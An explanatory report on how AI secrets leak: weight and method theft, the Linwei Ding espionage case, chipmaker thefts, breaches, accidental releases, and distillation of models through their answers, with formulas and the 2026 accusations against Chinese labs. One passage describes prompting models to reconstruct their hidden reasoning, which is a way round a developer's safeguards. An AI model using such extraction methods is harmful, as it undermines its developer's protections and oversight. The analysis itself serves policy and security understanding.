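# Leaks, security breaches and export controls in the contest over advanced AI

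## What can leak from an AI developer, and why do governments care?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models and keep much of what they know about building them secret. Some of this knowledge still leaks. Spies and employees can steal it, staff take it to new jobs, companies publish some of it on purpose and some by mistake, and rivals can learn from a model's answers to paying customers. Smugglers also move the specialised chips that developers use to train and run their models. Governments, above all the US government, worry that a rival country will gain cheaply what took years and billions of dollars to develop. They respond with prosecutions, security measures and export controls, which require government permission before listed goods, software or technology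 go to foreign places or people.

### How a frontier model is made

Developers first collect, clean and filter huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they then feed the data to a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Whenever the network makes an error, the training procedure adjusts the strength of its connections. These strengths are numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. In post-training, staff refine the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers, which takes less computing power than pre-training but a lot of human labour. Engineers then connect the model to a chat window, filters and other software. Bengio and colleagues estimate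 that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The developer also has to choose whether to make a model open-weight or closed. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, but outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's own service. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan told a committee of the US Congress that most of the top American models are closed and many of the top Chinese ones are open (Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). Nobody needs to steal weights that a company has released openly, though its data, training code and failed attempts may still be secret.

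### What a developer can lose

Some of the items below are physical, some are stored in files, and some exist mainly in people's heads. "Algorithmic secrets" are unpublished methods that let a developer get more capability from the same computing power, or compute. "Tacit knowledge" is practical skill that nobody has fully written down. The entries are rough, especially the time spans.

| What | How easily a rival can copy it | Would the owner notice? | How long it stays valuable |
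|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Not at all; a rival must obtain each one | Often not, since the maker has already sold it | Years, until newer chips outclass it |
| Chip designs | Easily as files, but few factories could use them | Only if someone monitors file transfers | A few product generations |
| Training code | Easily, though a large codebase is hard to use without its engineers | Only if someone monitors file transfers | Months to years |
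| Algorithmic secrets | Sometimes in a few sentences | Rarely | Weeks to years |
| Training data | Easily, but in bulk | More likely, because the transfer is large | Possibly several model generations |
| Model weights | Easily, as one very large file | More likely, because the transfer is large | Until rivals' own models catch up |
| Tacit knowledge | Slowly, by hiring or working alongside people | Yes, when the person resigns | Years, fading as methods change |
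| Model outputs | Easily, by anyone with an account | Sometimes, from odd patterns of use | Until better models are available |

Weights attract the most attention because they contain the results of all the earlier spending. According to a report by the research organisation RAND, quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, a thief with the weights could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. The security chief of Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting "that one file". The thief would still need chips to run the model, and his copy would stay as it was when stolen unless he could improve it himself.

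An AI developer's methods, or algorithmic secrets, can also leak. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, argues that a stolen method can help in every model the thief later trains. It cites an estimate that better methods halved the compute a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of the most valuable methods can be explained very briefly. Experts at a RAND workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the network design behind most current models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A method loses its value when a better one replaces it or when another laboratory discovers it independently, and independent discovery can happen within weeks.

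A stolen training recipe, however, is of little use to someone without the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, so the value of a leak depends a good deal on who receives it. An intelligence agency that wants a working hacking tool next month would prefer the weights, while a well-funded laboratory that trains its own models may get more from the methods. Close study of the weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them.

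Tacit knowledge is the hardest to transfer, and other leaked material is less useful without it. In testimony to a US congressional commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) gave the example of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto chips. Building one is difficult even with stolen designs, and keeping it running takes decades of experience spread across teams of engineers. Lohn expects this protection to weaken because companies are writing down their working knowledge for AI agents to use, and hackers can copy those records.

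A developer gives out its model's outputs every time the model answers a user. A rival can collect these answers in bulk and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. The developer can see the questions arriving, but it may struggle to tell a rival copying the model from a heavy user.

### Theft, accident, lawful spread and misuse of a service

US law is narrower than public argument, which tends to call all of this theft. Under the trade secret chapter of the U.S. Code, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect it and it has economic value because others do not know it. "Improper means" of getting it include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy. An employee who copies files for a competitor is a clear case.

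Leaks can be accidental. Someone might publish internal code by mistake or reveal too much about an unpublished result at a conference. A person who uses a trade secret leaked this way can still be liable if, before materially changing their position, they knew or had reason to know that it had reached them by mistake.

A good deal of AI know-how spreads lawfully, through publication, open weights, ordinary hiring, reverse engineering (taking a product apart to see how it works) and independent discovery. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed a form of the transformer's attention mechanism that needs less computation, and Chan reports that other Chinese laboratories, such as Z.ai, have adopted it. Independent discovery makes leaks especially hard to count, because it is difficult to tell from outside whether two laboratories arrived at the same method separately or one stole it from the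 other.

Misuse of a paid service doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. The customer has an account and receives only what the service is meant to deliver, but then uses the answers in a way that the contract forbids. In Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, the lawyer Sarah Tishler explains that buying a product and studying it is a standard form of reverse engineering, which is lawful. But the buyer of AI answers has usually agreed not to build a competing model with them, and Tishler considers it an open question whether breaking that promise amounts to improper means. The nearest precedent she finds is a case in which a bot took more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. A federal appeals court held that harvesting on that scale could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. Lohn told the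 commission in April 2026 that it was also uncertain whether the laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibit this kind of misuse.

### An engineer changes employer

An engineer who leaves one American AI developer for another might have a work laptop, memories of two years of failed experiments, and a paper she published with her old employer's permission.

The paper is the easy case because its contents are no longer secret, and her new colleagues could have read it before they hired her. Whether she has done anything wrong with the laptop depends on how she came to have it and what she does with it. If she loaded it with training code the week before she resigned, that is theft. If her old employer forgot to collect it, the files left by accident, and she does nothing wrong by sending it back unopened. If she instead opens it and uses the code, knowing what it is, that is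 misappropriation.

The law is less clear about what she remembers. She knows a dozen approaches that do not work, which could spare her new employer a lot of wasted compute. Lawyers call such knowledge "negative know-how", and the law firm Jones Day's *Severed Knowledge* (2025) traces how US courts have come to protect it in some cases. In one, a federal appeals court upheld a $70 million verdict over heart valve designs, none of which had become the final product. The jury had seen a presentation in which the defendant told its shareholders that knowing what had and had not worked gave it an advantage. In another case, a judge rejected a claim over "positive and negative learnings" as too vague. A Connecticut court once went much further and barred a man from a job with a rival pen maker, partly because he knew about "dead ends" in product testing. Jones Day describes such orders as rare.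 Under the federal statute in the U.S. Code, a court may not stop someone from taking a job, and any conditions it sets must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows". So she can take the job and use her general skill, but she probably cannot recite the old laboratory's log of failed runs, and the courts have not settled much of what falls in between.

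The same training recipe may exist at the same time as code on a laptop, as know-how in someone's head, and in outline in a paper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give this overlap as their reason for not matching each kind of secret to a separate kind of protection.

Now suppose that her new employer opens accounts on her former employer's service and asks her to write the questions that draw the most out of the model. That is misuse of a service, but the questioning technique may itself be a trade secret, as Tishler notes in a similar hypothetical.

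When an employee leaves one American company for another, her old employer loses out but the United States does not, and the country may even be better off if the new employer makes good use of her. If the new employer is in Beijing, the United States loses her skills to China. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, uses talent as its example of competition in which one nation's gain is another's loss (GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

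### Commercial and strategic competitiveness

GAO considers the United States competitive in AI when it at least matches other countries in reaching a chosen economic, societal or strategic outcome. How a leak is judged depends heavily on which outcome is chosen. Commercial competitiveness concerns market share, revenue and productivity, while strategic competitiveness concerns military, intelligence and cyber capability.

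A leak can damage a country's commercial position while barely affecting its security. Suppose a foreign company obtains an unpublished technique that halves the cost of running a chatbot. It can now undercut American prices around the world, but the technique does little for an army that could already afford to run the model. Other leaks can harm security without hurting business. Lohn notes that AI companies hold a backlog of thousands of newly found flaws in other people's software. A spy agency that stole the list could use it to break into foreign networks until someone repaired the flaws, and the AI companies might not lose any customers.

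Other leaks could do both military and commercial harm. In 2025 an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, argued that China could use a stolen unreleased model in military and cyber operations and also distil it into cheaper models that would take business from American firms. The military argument is more direct. The commercial loss would fall mainly outside China, because American companies withhold their services from China and China blocks them as well, so a copy used there would displace few American sales. Chan finds that developers from Japan to Africa are already building on Chinese open-weight models, which cost little or nothing to use. He attributes much of the progress behind those models to Chinese innovation, so American firms could lose business in these markets even without a leak.

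American export law combines military and economic aims. The statement of policy in the export control chapter of the U.S. Code includes preserving the country's "qualitative military superiority". It also ties national security to technological leadership, and that leadership to American firms being competitive in global markets. Officials must therefore weigh a control's economic effect both before and after imposing it. The two aims conflict when a control protects a military lead but loses American firms customers.

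### What an export licence is

Trade secret law protects an owner against other people, but export controls also restrict the owner, who may need a licence even to give its own technology away. A licence is government permission for a specific transaction, and about 95 percent of the items exported from the United States do not need one, according to the International Trade Administration's guide *U.S. Export Licenses*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main rules for goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, while the State Department handles most arms. Under the EAR, the need for a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020), and the exporter has to work out whether it needs one.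 The same chapter of the U.S. Code extends the controls to transfers of technology to foreign persons inside the United States, so the imagined engineer's nationality could matter even if she never left California.

Officials from the Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review a company's licence application alongside BIS, and any disagreements go through a dispute procedure. BIS also checks how foreign buyers use what they receive, investigates suspected violations and seeks penalties. It maintains the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may receive controlled exports only under licence. BIS is a small agency, with 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). Since 2013, its enforcement staff had grown from 171 positions to 247, while the staff who review licences and write the rules had gone from 217 to 218, even as the government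 greatly expanded its controls on Russia and China.

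## How have AI secrets escaped so far?

Most of what the public knows about AI leaks comes from criminal trials, lawsuits between companies and a few corporate admissions. This record covers only the thefts that somebody noticed and made public, so it probably includes more careless thieves than careful ones. The fullest account concerns a Google engineer who copied thousands of pages about the company's AI data centres while trying to build a business in China.

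### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that connect thousands of chips to train a single large model. According to The Wire China, a magazine that covered his trial, he began talking to a recruiter in China in 2020. The recruiter introduced him to six Chinese companies, with little success. One thought he had too little experience with GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip. Another worried that Google engineers might not adapt well elsewhere because Google builds so much of its own infrastructure.

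In May 2022 Ding spoke by video with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up. That same month he began uploading Google documents to a personal account. Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer in June, at about $14,000 a month. In August the chairman asked him to tell the staff about Google's internal library. Ding answered that the documents were confidential, "but knowledge is not" once someone has left the job. That is roughly correct under trade secret law, but he had already copied nearly 600 documents by then.

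He kept copying until the spring of 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors argued that 105 of them contained trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026), lists their subjects: Google's own AI chips (Tensor Processing Units), its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The charges did not involve any model's weights.

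Ding and the chairman of Rongshu pitched a business based on chip clusters to several large Chinese investors, but none invested. Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that trains and funds start-ups. Prosecutors said that his demonstration video showed Google's technology, and that he set up an email account in the name of a Google vice-president he had never met to supply his own reference. MiraclePlus accepted him and took a 7 percent stake in his new company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. In slides at a public event in Beijing that November, he promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform for Chinese conditions. He also courted state-owned firms and applied to a Shanghai government programme that recruits talent from abroad.

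Google nearly caught Ding in early December 2023. Its security staff had noticed 66 files he had uploaded, some containing information about employees, and suspected he might be planning to change jobs and take colleagues with him. An investigator questioned him by video. Ding was in China at the time, and an intern was swiping his badge at the office at his request. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case.

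At the end of the month, somebody outside Google told the company about the Beijing presentation. Google suspended Ding's access within about an hour, and in early January the FBI searched his home the day before his flight back to China. The tip came nineteen months after the first upload. Google's witnesses explained that its software records six million uploads and downloads a day, and that Ding's method of copying the text had removed details the software uses to recognise confidential material.

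### From fourteen convictions to seven

Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft in March 2024. In February 2025 they expanded the charges to seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each for every category of secret. A jury in San Francisco convicted him on all fourteen counts in January 2026, after less than three hours of deliberation. An FBI official called it the first conviction on economic espionage charges related to AI.

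To prove theft, the government had to show that Ding took secrets belonging to Google. Espionage also required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, and Judge Vince Chhabria doubted that the jury had heard any. He objected mainly to the timing. The theft prosecutors described at trial was complete by April 2023, but their evidence of Ding's interest in state-controlled bodies dated from that September and October. Chhabria called the link a "real stretch" at a hearing in June 2026, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors replied that Ding could have planned from the beginning to make his company succeed by working with the state. They also pointed to December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his own computer, but Chhabria said they had never presented this download to the jury as a theft.

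In August Chhabria threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions but let the seven for theft stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives it as $2,500.

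The Justice Department is appealing to restore the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in, or benefiting from, significant theft of American trade secrets. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

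The documented harm from Ding's actions is small. Prosecutors valued the files by the work they could save. One told the jury that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" of a machine that Google took more than ten years to build, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. A defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild even part of the system from the 105 documents. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the files to anybody, according to The Wire China. His lawyers told the court that Google had suffered no actual loss. They cited the judge's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his start-up off the ground, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

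These findings are better evidence of Ding's limitations than of the value of the documents. An experienced team with plenty of chips might have learned a good deal from the same pages, and Google could not have stopped the documents from reaching such a team during the nineteen months.

### xAI's suit against OpenAI

Rival American laboratories also accuse each other of taking secrets, usually after staff change jobs. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued OpenAI in September 2025. xAI claimed that its former employees had taken confidential information, including source code, to their new jobs at OpenAI.

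Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that eight people had left xAI for OpenAI at around the same time, but that xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026) reported that xAI also had not alleged that the new employees used stolen secrets once they arrived.

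xAI's second attempt relied on an engineer called Xuechen Li. It argued that OpenAI had wanted to learn from him about Grok's development and about advanced training techniques. OpenAI answered that Li had never worked there and that it neither had nor wanted xAI's secrets, according to Konduparty (2026), writing in the American Bazaar. In June Lin dismissed the case for good. Asking a recruit to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, she held, in a decision covered by Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

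Lin was ruling on whether xAI's allegations, if true, would make OpenAI liable. She did not decide whether anyone had taken files from xAI, which is suing a former engineer separately. The case therefore doesn't document a loss, but it shows how hard it is to hold a competitor responsible for what new staff bring with them. An interviewer who asks what a candidate worked on last year may learn something valuable even if neither of them mentions a secret. Such a conversation usually leaves no evidence for the old employer to find, unlike Ding's uploads, which were logged.

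### Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea

Companies that make AI chips have dealt with leaks of secrets for longer than AI laboratories have, and prosecutors in Taiwan and South Korea treat these leaks as a matter of national security. Much of the secret know-how concerns manufacturing. Making a modern chip takes hundreds of steps, and a factory may need years to find settings that produce few defective chips.

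Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI processors. In 2025, during routine monitoring, the company noticed unusual access to files about its 2-nanometre process, then its most advanced. That August Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers who had worked at TSMC and asked for prison terms of up to 14 years. They alleged that one of the three had left to work for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip-making machines, and had then persuaded former colleagues to share confidential material. They said he wanted to help Tokyo Electron improve its machines so that TSMC would choose them for its 2-nanometre production lines. Tokyo Electron said that month that it had dismissed an employee and found no sign that the information had reached third parties. In December prosecutors charged its Taiwanese subsidiary with failing to prevent the theft.

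The alleged beneficiary was a supplier from a friendly country that wanted to sell TSMC more equipment, rather than the Chinese rival people usually imagine in such cases. The harm to Taiwan would have come mainly from losing control over who held the process.

The South Korean cases involve China more directly, and the sums are far larger. In December 2025 prosecutors in Seoul charged ten people over the transfer of a Samsung memory process to CXMT, a Chinese chipmaker that had hired several former Samsung employees. These memory chips sit beside the processor in an AI system and feed it data. The prosecutors said that one researcher had copied several hundred manufacturing steps by hand before leaving Samsung, and that CXMT's engineers had then adapted them to their own equipment. The prosecutors estimated that Samsung lost 5 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in sales in 2024 alone, and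 put the total damage at tens of trillions of won.

These estimates need some caution because a prosecutor has reason to choose a high figure. Lost sales are also hard to attribute to one theft when the competitor has state funding, its own engineers and a large home market. Even so, the alleged Korean theft differs from the Ding case because CXMT already had the factories, machines and experienced staff to use the instructions.

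### Break-ins from outside

Hackers linked to China were stealing from American technology companies well before the current AI boom. In his testimony, Lohn cites Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign that took intellectual property from several of the largest of these companies. He adds that today's AI developers are often young companies with little experience of sophisticated espionage.

The best-known intrusion at an AI developer happened at OpenAI in early 2023. A hacker got into the company's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where employees discussed new technology. According to The Cipher Brief, the details were about how AI systems were designed. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board that April, but they did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data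 and seemed to be a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024. No one has shown that the stolen discussions helped a competitor, though outsiders probably would not know if they had.

Hackers linked to the Chinese and Russian governments broke into Microsoft email systems within a year of each other, when the company was OpenAI's main supplier of computing power. In mid-2023 a group linked to China read the email of about 25 organisations that used Microsoft's services, including the US State and Commerce Departments. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russian intelligence had broken into the email accounts of some of its senior leaders and its security and legal staff, and it later said the Russians had used what they found to reach some of its source code. Neither disclosure mentioned stolen AI models. But both groups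 got in even though Microsoft had far more money and security staff than most AI laboratories, and the Russians had weeks to read the email.

Suppliers can lose data too. In November 2025 OpenAI told customers that an attacker had copied data from Mixpanel, a company it used to analyse traffic on its website for developers. The data included names and email addresses but no conversations, passwords or model files. It would be little use for building a model, but it could help someone write convincing fraudulent emails to those customers.

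### Releases nobody intended

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan, and they spread by file-sharing. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not recall those people had already downloaded. Within weeks, volunteers were running the smaller versions on ordinary laptops.

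In June 2023, two US senators wrote to Meta with concerns about fraud and other abuse. The leak's more visible effect was a burst of experimentation by hobbyists and academics, and Meta seems to have found the result acceptable. In July it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. The leak would have done far more harm to a company that had planned to make its money by selling access to LLaMA.

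Mistral, a French developer, had a similar leak in January 2024. An unfamiliar model appeared online, and users soon noticed that its answers resembled those of one of Mistral's closed models. Within days the company's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a copy of an older model.

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent, in a routine software update. The company blamed human error and said that no customer data had been exposed. The code ran on users' own machines, so it did not contain the weights of the underlying model, but it revealed how the agent was organised and what unfinished features were planned. Lohn points out that it also contained a routine for poisoning the models of anyone who tried to copy the product by distillation. Competitors who read the code now know to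 look for that routine.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no developer appears to have confirmed one since. Reports in 2026 of China-linked access to Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, refer to use of the model, not to its weights being taken. The LLaMA and Mistral weights did leak, but apparently through people the developer or its customer had trusted with a copy.

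One explanation is that such thefts are rare. Lohn told the commission that until recently China had limited reason to steal AI. Its own models were about half a year behind the leading American models, and its companies had easier ways to learn from American work. A thief would be taking a risk to get weights that might be out of date within a year. The files are also large, which makes their theft easier to notice.

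Lohn thinks these incentives are changing. The best models now give an advantage in hacking, and developers withhold some of them, such as Mythos, from the public. A government can't open an account to find out what Mythos can do, so it has more reason to break in.

The other explanation is that thefts have happened, but the victims either never noticed or kept quiet. The cases above give this some support. Google learned from an outsider about an employee who had been copying files for a year and was advertising its technology on a public stage. OpenAI knew about its own breach and said nothing for more than a year. The law does little to make companies disclose breaches. Lohn describes the reporting duties in two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, as generic, and suggests that the federal cybersecurity agency could order developers to report breaches.

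An intelligence service that stole a model would have every reason to run it in private, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no government has stolen one. It is better evidence that no company is selling a stolen model under another name, because thousands of people test each new release and compare it with the others. They recognised Mistral's leaked model within a few days.

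## How does distillation copy a model's abilities through its answers?

To distil a model, known as the teacher, engineers send it questions that require the skill they want to copy. They discard the poor answers and train another model, the student, to reproduce the rest. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. The dispute between the United States and China concerns companies that distil somebody else's model without permission.

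### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Researchers at Google gave the technique its name. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to move what a large, slow network had learned into a small one that could serve many users. One of their test cases was a network that recognises handwritten digits. For each image, the network gives every digit from 0 to 9 a raw score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

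$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of digit $i$, $q_i$ is its probability, and $T$ is a "temperature" that is normally 1.

The probabilities of the wrong digits are useful because they show which other digits an image resembles. At the normal temperature, they are too small to affect training much. If the teacher gives an image of a 2 scores of 12 for "2", 4 for "3" and 0 for "7", then, ignoring the other digits, the probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 99.97 percent, 0.03 percent and less than 0.001 percent. At a temperature of 4, they become 84, 11 and 4 percent, and the student can learn that this 2 looks rather like a 3.

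Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a quantity called the loss. Hinton and colleagues used a weighted average of two losses:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log q_i\Big) + \lambda\,\big(-\log q'_c\big)$$

The first part compares the student's probabilities $q_i$ with the teacher's $p_i$ at the same high temperature, and it is smallest when the two match. The second part rewards the student for giving a high probability, $q'_c$, to the correct digit $c$ at a temperature of 1. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts, and a low value generally worked best. Raising the temperature reduces the first part's effect on the student's weights by a factor of about $1/T^2$, so the formula multiplies that part by $T^2$ to compensate.

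The large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when it learned from the correct labels alone, but only 74 when it also learned from the large network's probabilities. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a single setting that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

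### When the copier sees only text

A language model also runs a softmax each time it adds a token (a word or piece of a word) to its answer, choosing among many thousands of possible tokens. Its owner can record all of their probabilities, but a customer usually receives only the tokens that the model picked. The loss for an outsider's student is therefore simpler:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

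In this formula, $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the teacher's token at position $t$, and $q$ is the probability the student assigns to that token given everything before it. Developers use the same loss to train models on examples written by people.

A student model learns less from each example when an outsider trains it only on the teacher's written answers than when the teacher's owner trains it. If the teacher was 60 percent likely to continue with "so" and 40 percent likely to continue with "therefore", its owner can pass on both numbers, while the outsider sees only one word. Over a great many answers, the outsider's student can still learn roughly the right proportions, because likelier words appear more often, but a one-in-a-million choice will hardly ever appear. The outsider needs more answers than the owner would, but does not need access to the inside of the model.

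Hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle. Some models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps can teach a student how to solve a problem as well as the solution itself. When OpenAI released o1, its first such model, in 2024, it hid the steps and showed users a summary. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University tried to recover the steps by asking the smaller o1-mini to expand on its summaries, according to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey of attempts to reproduce o1. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek of asking Claude models to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. Text produced this way may differ from the teacher's actual steps, but it can still be good training material if it leads to the right answer.

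A teacher model can also write practice problems or grade the student model's work. The student attempts each problem many times, and training makes it more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. This is called reinforcement learning, and Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for it.

### An experiment with about 5,000 answers

The Shanghai team (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) described its method in unusual detail in *O1 Replication Journey*. The team started with olympiad-level mathematics problems, removed those that depended on a picture, required a proof or lacked a labelled answer, and kept those with numerical answers. It then collected long solutions from OpenAI's model.

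To see whether this mathematical material would help with other tasks, the researchers selected about 5,000 solutions in which the model reflected on its own work. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to translate these into Chinese, for a total of 10,750 question-and-answer pairs in the two languages. They tested Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, before and after training it on these pairs.

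| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and general questions, first set | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| Planning and general questions, second set | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Resisting false claims in a question | 89.70 | 92.65 |
| Short factual questions, English | 10.58 | 10.41 |
| Short factual questions, Chinese | 47.08 | 45.76 |
| General factual questions, Chinese | 69.08 | 62.65 |
| Safety, Flames test | 91.0 | 92.5 |
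| Safety, WildSafety test | 92.0 | 86.5 |

The student gave fuller and better-organised answers, but its knowledge of facts did not improve, and it began to make up the results of internet searches it could not run. The evidence for the gains on general questions is three experts' marks for 100 questions. The student was compared with the original Qwen model, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from OpenAI's model and how much any collection of long, careful solutions would have produced.

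The paper's best-known result comes from a separate run, which trained a version of Qwen built for mathematics on tens of thousands of examples. That student solved 13 of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, while o1-preview, an early release of o1, solved 12. The student's teacher, o1-mini, solved 21.

### What distillation cannot supply

Distillation works best for habits that show in the text, such as working through a problem in steps, using software tools or laying out a program. Facts transfer less well because each answer contains only a few. Skills that the teacher never displays transfer worst. This may be one reason why the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which American officials accuse of copying Anthropic's Fable, did poorly at hacking. British and American government testers found its hacking abilities well below those of other frontier models, according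 to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

A student model can surpass its teacher if its training goes beyond imitation. Engineers can discard the teacher's wrong answers and train on the right ones, and reinforcement learning lets the student find solutions that the teacher never gave. A company can also distil one skill and develop others itself. Huang and colleagues argue that a student can never truly surpass its teacher, which is a fair description only of a student that does nothing but imitate. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar claim about China in September 2026, and it is too strong for the same reasons. "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," he said, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

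Anthropic warns that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards against misuse, such as refusals to help with biological weapons. Imitating answers to mathematics problems doesn't teach a student to refuse anything. But Alibaba had already given the Shanghai student safety training, and its average score on three safety tests fell only from 94.3 to 93.0 percent after distillation. A distilled model's safety depends a good deal on what its makers do besides copying.

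The copier also needs a student model that is already capable, and making one takes a lot of compute. Huang and colleagues could use just 10,750 examples because Alibaba had already pre-trained their student. American agencies accuse Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens from American models, but pre-training a large model uses trillions, so the copied text is a small part of what a student learns from, though it may be the most useful part. The student's many attempts during reinforcement learning take more compute, and so does serving customers. DeepSeek is one of the accused companies, yet it had to return to American Nvidia chips for its V4 model after failing to train it on Huawei's, according to Lawfare.

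### The accusations of 2026

In February, OpenAI and Anthropic both accused Chinese companies of copying American models. OpenAI wrote to a House committee that DeepSeek and others were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to do so, according to testimony that Yusuf Mahmood gave the committee in April.

Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had gone through resellers who spread requests over many accounts. MiniMax was responsible for about four-fifths of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

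Anthropic said it had traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said other companies had seen the same customers behave in the same way. Anthropic did not publish records that an outsider could check, and it has an interest in the matter as a competitor and a supporter of controls on chip exports to China.

The White House also made this accusation on 23 April, in memorandum NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that campaigns based mainly in China used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract abilities from American models, Asia Times reported. He promised to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate their defences and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* points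 out that these steps had no consequences yet for the Chinese laboratories. The State Department reportedly told its diplomats the next day to warn other governments, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

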